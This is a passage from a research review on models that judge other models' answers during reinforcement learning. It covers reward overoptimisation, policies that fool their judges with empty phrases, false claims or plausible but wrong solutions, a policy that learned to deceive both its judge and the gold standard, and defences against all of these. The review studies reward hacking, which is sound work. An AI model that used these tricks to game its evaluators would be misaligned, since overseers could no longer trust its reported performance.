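Now $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and $m$ is the rating of the generator's written assessment. The table shows the reward when $m = 1$.

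| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives more reward for reporting that its proof has failed than for presenting the flawed proof as correct, and it receives the most for finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. For the hardest competition problems, the final model started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The rise in the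 average rating of the verifier's criticisms, from 0.85 to 0.96, is less convincing because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also part of the training reward.

### Successors in 2026

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a similar system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The team largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but removed the reward for honest self-assessment. That reward is evidently not essential when each proof gets separate judgements. The two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether it helps.

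The competition also exposed a weakness in the judges. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. At the end of the contest, the system's verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated its total score at about 32 points. The error in these estimates came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, and more votes from similar models would probably not have revealed it.

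Such errors seem to be common. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether models reject flawed proofs for reasons that match the experts'. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so for 55.8% of flawed proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recognised more than 95% of valid proofs but only 32.0% of flawed ones. If only the verdict counted, the average rate for flawed proofs would be 12.3 points higher, so judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. This supports DeepSeek's decision to check the criticisms as well as the scores. *LeanPRM* (2026) adds an outside check to the judge's training by using the proof checker Lean to supervise verifiers of ordinary-language proofs.

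### Work that has no check

Most of the work people value, such as essays and business plans, can't be verified by a compiler or proof checker. Defenders of self-reward can argue that a model might learn to judge on tasks that can be verified, then apply that skill to other tasks. Moonshot relies on this transfer when it trains Kimi K2's critic on mathematics and uses it to judge writing.

Some evidence is encouraging but limited. Training on code improved Absolute Zero's mathematics, but that result concerns solving rather than judging. Chen and colleagues found that better solvers were also better judges, but they compared the two skills on the same kind of task.

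The evidence closest to the question is discouraging. Shao and colleagues report that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The skill did not carry over even from one part of mathematics to another, and the remedy began with expert labels. *AdvancedMathBench* similarly concludes that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily bring better verification. The step from mathematics to essays is unlikely to be easier.

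A model might still recognise good writing that it can't produce. Davidson and colleagues call this an aesthetic gap, and note that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. Without an objective measure, it is hard to tell whether models prefer that output for its quality or for a style they like. Researchers could test this directly by training a judge only on tasks whose answers can be checked, and comparing its verdicts on writing with those of careful readers before and after the training.

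Another approach is to give the judge tools that the policy lacks. Simonds and colleagues suggest that a judge could run code to test an algorithm or use a physics simulator to check a prediction. They also give the example of a bolt design, which a judge can assess against its requirements even though a program covering every design rule would take too long to write. Tools allow outside checks on more kinds of work, but only on the parts they can measure. A simulator can test whether a bolt will hold, for example, while the quality of a eulogy has no comparable test.

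## Whether training teaches a model to fool its judge

Even a fixed judge can accept more wrong answers as training goes on. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong in all eight attempts, but its judge accepts one of the answers. Under GRPO, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the accepted mistake. On problems the model cannot solve, the judge's errors are the only source of reward. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the optimiser makes accepted answers more common regardless of why the judge accepted them.

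To find out whether, and how much, a model learns to fool its judge in practice, researchers need a gold standard, a more trusted measure of quality that is not used in training.

### A gold standard that rises and then falls

Human ratings are the obvious gold standard, but collecting enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and used the large one to check whether the policy's answers had really improved.

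They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score $R$ rose at first and later fell, along curves that two short formulas describe well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

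Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score initially rises with distance, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain as the distance grows. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. The formula for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

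For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers would raise the small reward model's score further but make the chosen answers worse. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

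Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to accurately predict results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, a failure that a KL penalty is meant to prevent.

But the penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

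The formula also gives a reason to keep updating the reward model. Suppose $k$ fresh reward models each cover an equal share of the total distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. Each stage then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the stages together give

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

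More updates increase the last term and raise the gold score. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and it must break down once the stages become very short. It also assumes that the gold standard labels new answers at every stage, whereas a judge that trains on its own verdicts gets no such corrections.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold standard is itself a model, so their curves don't capture any difference between its scores and what people want. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

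### More comparisons help only slowly

A reward model that has learned from more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. In their simplified model, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is below $\log(pM)$, the gain can grow with $\sqrt{K}$, much like the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the comparisons contain too little information for any further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

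Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so they don't show how well the formula describes reinforcement learning.

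### Inflated scores without any training

A model's judgement can also drift away from human judgement within a single conversation. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model scored each draft against a rubric and gave feedback, and another rewrote the essay. Human readers scored the drafts against the same rubric. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

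The shared conversation seems to have caused the inflated scores. When the same GPT-3.5 judge saw each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. With GPT-4, the inflation was smaller, and the human scores also improved in the later rounds.

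A score can be inflated even when it comes from an accurate answer key. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better on a fixed set of tasks. Some changes score better by luck, and the system keeps those too. When the system reused the same 16 tasks, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A rising score therefore needs to be checked on new tasks.

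### Empty phrases that pass as answers

Sometimes a policy earns its reward in a much cruder way, without solving the problem at all. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge when its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct even though it had been given the right answer and only had to say whether the response matched.

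The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the judges accepted them on a set of general questions.

| Judge | Average of the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
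| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |

A judge with a low false-positive rate on one set of questions could have a higher rate on another. On a different dataset, o1 accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 10.8% of the time. Even a rate of a few percent can matter in training, because a policy that happens to produce the phrase can then use it on every problem.

This weakness was easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. The new judge almost never accepted the ten empty responses, even though none of them was in its training data, and it still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

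Developers can spot an empty phrase as soon as they read the policy's output. Training can also produce wrong answers that look like normal solutions, which are harder to notice. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published weaknesses a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge.

### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested self-reward on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a loop like the original one. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then judged them without access to the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds and repeated the experiment three times, measuring true accuracy on the 1,319 test questions with an answer key that neither the policy nor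 the judge had access to.

Acting as its own judge, the model accepted 71.6% of its answers to school maths problems before training and 93.8% after. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%, so it still got about four in five problems wrong.

The wrong answers had changed. On a sample of 128 test questions, Zhou had the original judge score the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The judge passed 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The later wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong. A preference for long answers, which had complicated Yuan and colleagues' results, therefore does not explain the rise.

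To test whether the training method was inflating the judge's pass rate, Zhou ran the same loop with rewards based on exact matches to the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than one point. When the judge's verdicts were the reward instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points with no gain in accuracy. Both runs used DPO, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts.

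### Where there is room for a gap

Zhou also derived a limit on how far the judge's pass rate can exceed the truth. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1 - a$$

Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones. The pass rate is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$, which exceeds the accuracy by 0.72, close to the maximum possible gap of 0.8. If the same judge scored a policy with 90% accuracy, the pass rate would be 0.99 and the gap only 0.09.

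The limit is just another way of saying that a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. It sets the maximum possible inflation, but experiments are needed to measure how much inflation training produces. The table compares the maximum with the measured inflation, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training (%) | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
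| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning allowed | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

As the table shows, the large gaps come from an artificial setting. Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format with no room to reason properly, which kept its accuracy low on problems it could otherwise mostly solve. Zhou did this to vary accuracy without changing the task, but nobody would train a maths model this way. When the policy could reason, the gap was small.

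In the run with reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so the small gap does not mean that the judge had become reliable. The gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers. On harder problems, where the policy made more mistakes, a judge with the same error rate would leave a much larger gap.

Training also does not always lead to hacking where there is room for it. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same, but in the other two it did not rise. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, probably because it was a strict judge that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

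These results are consistent with the successes that Simonds and colleagues and He and colleagues had with Countdown, where the judge only has to check a line of arithmetic. To judge a word problem, a model has to notice when a solution misreads the question or skips a step, which is close to solving the problem again.

### Wrong answers that also fool other judges

If the policy had only learned its own judge's quirks, a different judge should catch the errors. Zhou showed the 4B model's wrong answers to judges not used in training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in the run with the lowest acceptance rates.

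| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, including models from other companies and a model more than three times the policy's size. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in this run, only slightly less than the 57% that the strictest of the three accepted by itself. Across all three runs, the three judges together let through an average of 65%.

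If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. The actual figure is higher because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Zhou attributes this overlap to all three responding to how plausible a solution looks. Making an answer look more plausible therefore makes every judge more likely to accept it, and no voting rule can reject an answer that all the judges accept.

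Using the three judges together as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. The policy had to satisfy three judges at once, so it learned to make errors that were more generally convincing.

### Answering before judging

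To make the judge harder to fool, Zhou told it to solve each problem itself before giving a verdict and to reject any answer it was unsure about. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

It cannot have been solving the problems independently. If a judge works out its own answer and accepts only answers that match, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate can therefore be no higher than its own error rate on those problems:

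$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them in its role as judge, so the rate should have been at most 7%. A rate ten times as high means that the answer on display had influenced the judge's own supposed solution.

Zhou then changed the order of the steps. The judge could still see the proposed answer, but it had to write its own answer before comparing the two, and its verdict was "correct" only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. When the judge solved the problems without seeing the proposed answer, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Llama-3.1-8B also improved when it had to commit to an answer first, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

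When the judge that solved the problems blind supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs, so the pass rate did not inflate. But accuracy stayed about the same. The exact-match reward had also raised accuracy by only about 3 points, which suggests that this short training loop could not improve the model much even with correct verdicts.

The remedy also depends on the judge being much better than the policy at solving the problems. Here they were the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%, because the policy's answer format suppressed its reasoning. In ordinary self-reward, both could reason equally well. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own would then reward agreement between two attempts by the same model, much like a majority vote, and the sharpening argument of He and colleagues would apply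 again.

Selecting programs with a weak judge can raise the judge's pass rate without making the programs better. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, this time with normal reasoning, and used a judge to select one, without any training. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, its pass rate was 20 points higher than the true success rate with one program to choose from, and 59 points higher with 16. The true success rate of the selected programs hardly changed. Making the 1.7B judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. Committing first reduced an 8B judge's gap on the same programs from 38 points to 23.

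Having the judge commit to its own answer first is simplest when the answer is a number or a short phrase that a program can compare. Two good essays on the same subject may be very different, so writing its own essay doesn't help a judge much. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but did not try this.

### Judges that reason before scoring

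Most requests people make of chatbots are open-ended, with no answer key to reveal the gap. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (March 2026) studied such requests with the gold-standard design of Gao and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to judge answers using those scores. They then used these judges to train policies and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

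Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning, where they got a higher reward the closer their scores were to gpt-oss-120b's.

Training against judges that did not reason produced the same pattern seen in 2022. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges only delayed the fall. KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request.

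With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted this difference between those with and without reasoning. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet only the 4B judge led to policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly at the end of training.

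Reasoning judges did not solve the problem, although these numbers alone suggest that they did. When Liu and colleagues read the output of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Its responses instead contained false statements that misled the judge about the request and the quality of the response. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. The policy probably learned this strategy when its scores suddenly rose.

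The strategy fooled both the judge and the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues rewrote the scoring prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times, including with rules aimed at this strategy, but it still failed to detect the deception.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The deceptive policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical requests. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, also used deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. Policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

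Further experiments suggest that reasoning judges led the policy to such general deception because they had been trained to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When judges learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, the policies went back to the usual rise and fall. Policies also received higher final scores from gpt-oss-120b when their judges wrote about 980 tokens before scoring than when they wrote about 200 or 40. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also share its weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to fool the judge will also fool gpt-oss-120b.

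A gold-standard judge reveals reward hacking only when the policy cannot fool it as well. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned tricks that did not fool gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, so the scores it gave them fell and exposed the reward hacking. The policies trained with reasoning judges learned tricks that fooled it too, so their scores rose and hid the problem.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate a reward model. Four years later, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to manipulate one through ordinary reinforcement learning.

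### From small models to the largest

Experiments by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues show that a policy can raise its judged score a great deal without improving, and that its answers can fool models that had no part in its training. Approval from a second model, or from a panel of them, is therefore weak evidence that self-reward has worked. Zhou needed an answer key to detect the failure, and Liu and colleagues needed people to read the responses.

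The policies in both studies had at most 14 billion parameters, and the strongest judge, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Their results are hard to extrapolate to the largest models of late 2026, because judges and policies improve together. Better judges are harder to fool in some ways. GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and o1 and Claude 4 rarely accepted empty phrases. But a better policy may also learn to exploit subtler errors in the judge. Gao and colleagues found that a policy's size made little difference to when its gold score peaked, although they compared only two sizes and neither policy was capable of deliberate manipulation.

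The best evidence from a larger model comes from Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, in which a Gemini policy without a critic learned to impersonate its judge. As training continued, the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less. Reward hacking is therefore not confined to small open models. However, that judge was weaker than the policy, whereas in self-reward the two are equally capable.

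Updating the judge during training might keep it ahead of the policy, but it might also make it harder to notice when the policy fools the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a policy and a judge adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. It is still unclear whether this happens in the largest models.

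Given Zhou's limit on the gap, a test on GSM8K would probably find little inflation, because today's largest models make almost no mistakes on school maths and a judge would have few wrong answers to accept. The gap could be largest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also where self-reward would be most useful. A direct test would train a leading model on its own verdicts, using problems it solves about a fifth of the time, and compare its pass rate under those verdicts with its pass rate under an answer key that it never sees.

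## What decides how far a judge is fooled, and what helps

Some judges are much harder to fool than others when a policy trains on their scores. One explanation is the gap in ability between policy and judge, since a policy more capable than its judge can make mistakes the judge can't detect. In that case, oversight gets harder whenever an older model has to judge a newer one. Another explanation is the quality of the judge itself, regardless of the policy, in which case developers can mostly solve the problem by choosing a better judge.

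### A weaker judge or a worse one

Kenton and colleagues argue that how far a judge is fooled depends on the gap in ability between the policy and the judge. The judge in their debate experiments could solve about 67% of the maths problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the weakened judge faster than the normal one. With a critic and a rebuttal, the policy trained with the weakened judge became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic alone.

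This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because weakening the judge both widens the gap and lowers the judge's quality. Separating them requires pairings with similar gaps but different judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

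For each pairing, Wang set a cutoff at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. If $f_0$ is the judge's false-positive rate at that point and $f$ is its rate later, the "fooled fraction" is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

The value of $h$ is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers late in training than it did at first, and 1 if it accepts them all. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, so $h$ was 0.31/0.84, or 0.37.

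Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the seven judges that the 0.5B policy trained against. The policy solved 33% of test problems before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
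|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33 |

Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69 for AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, and −0.30 for the gap between judge and policy, with an interval that included zero. One comparison directly contradicts the gap explanation. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, so it should have taken at least as long to fool, but the policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

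Training against a judge raised average accuracy by at most about 4 points in any pairing. To test whether the judges' rewards limited the gains, Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had limited that policy. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so the short training run may have been unable to improve it with any reward.

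Wang says that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. The measure of the gap combines the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, so with only two policies it mostly tracks the AUC. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang's results therefore apply mainly to judges at least as strong as the policy, while Kenton and colleagues studied a weaker judge. Quality may matter most while the judge is stronger than the policy, and the gap may become important once the policy overtakes it.

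Better judges also helped in medicine. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared two models that checked answers against rubrics, using a panel of other models as the gold standard. A policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76–82% of criteria, peaked at step 200 and then got worse. A policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92%, was still improving at the end. But the panel rejected 15–21% of the medical criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly credited during training.

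### A flaw that the policy can find

A judge that is more accurate on average can still be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a DeepSeek model with a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

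A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed answer and the judge then rewards it. The study combines the two conditions in a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of them that show the flaw, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded answers with that flaw per step at the start of training.

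Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it offers no solution and claims that its "advanced algorithms" have shown the answer to be correct, which the judge accepts 61% of the time. In another 0.5% it claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer, which the judge accepts 90% of the time. The claim about algorithms has an exposure of 3.1 accepted answers per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61), compared with 1.2 for the claim about theorems. The policy should therefore exploit the claim about algorithms first, even though the claim about theorems would look like the bigger problem in a test of the judge alone. The acceptance rates and rounded frequencies come from two flaws in the study, and the policy did exploit the claim about algorithms first in both runs.

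Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. The researchers also made predictions for nine runs with three held-out judges. In eight of the nine, exposure correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit any flaw. Policies exploited a flaw in five of these runs, and exposure identified the first one exploited in all five, while the false-positive rate alone identified it in three.

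All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, of which the policy initially solved about 17%, compared with 76% of the easy ones. GRPO compares the answers in a group, so a trick that the judge accepts gets a much larger advantage when most of the other answers fail.

The researchers had to plant the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on them, because only 19 of its 174,760 answers before that contained any of the 14 known tricks they were looking for. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw. In four of the six runs with a planted pair, the judge accepted the lower-exposure flaw more often than the other, and in three of those four, the lower-exposure flaw later took over. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) independently supports the basic idea. It trained the same policy against several degraded graders and concluded that policies exploit leniency towards behaviour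 they can already reach.

A weak policy makes ordinary mistakes all the time, so they have high exposure from the start without being planted. In one of Wang's examples, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31, and the 7B judge accepted this. Zhou proposed a similar score for a policy's wrong answers in general, equal to the judge's false-positive rate times the policy's error rate. In eight of Wang's pairings, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fooled fraction, compared with 0.76 for AUC alone.

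Unlike the gap explanation, this takes the policy into account, because a weaker policy produces more wrong answers for the judge to accept. A stronger policy's errors may be harder to spot, which could offset this effect, but Wang's policies were too small to test that. Eight pairings are also very few. Another measure reached 0.95 on the same eight but then did no better than AUC on three new judges.

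### Limiting how far the policy moves

The easiest defence is to keep the policy close to its starting point, usually with a KL penalty. The evidence on this penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that it did not prevent reward hacking. But it did help in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a policy on GSM8K against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge by adding brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty and gradient regularisation each largely prevented this. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients and so favours solutions whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. It gave higher final accuracy than the KL penalty.

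In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the direction of the updates. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. Reinforcement learning can then update the weights only along those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using maths problems with a planted loophole. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

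| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse here, so its success against the small judge may not carry over to other kinds of reward hacking. The trusted directions worked much better, but they require clean training data, which is hard to get for tasks where nobody can check the answers. With only one direction allowed, the policy did not fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps, but it had less freedom to learn. The loophole was planted, so it is unknown whether the method would stop a policy from learning to write plausible errors for a model judge.

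### Adding more judges

Using several judges multiplies the compute needed for judging, and it helps less than one might expect because judges make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

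A standard formula shows why a larger panel would not solve this. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

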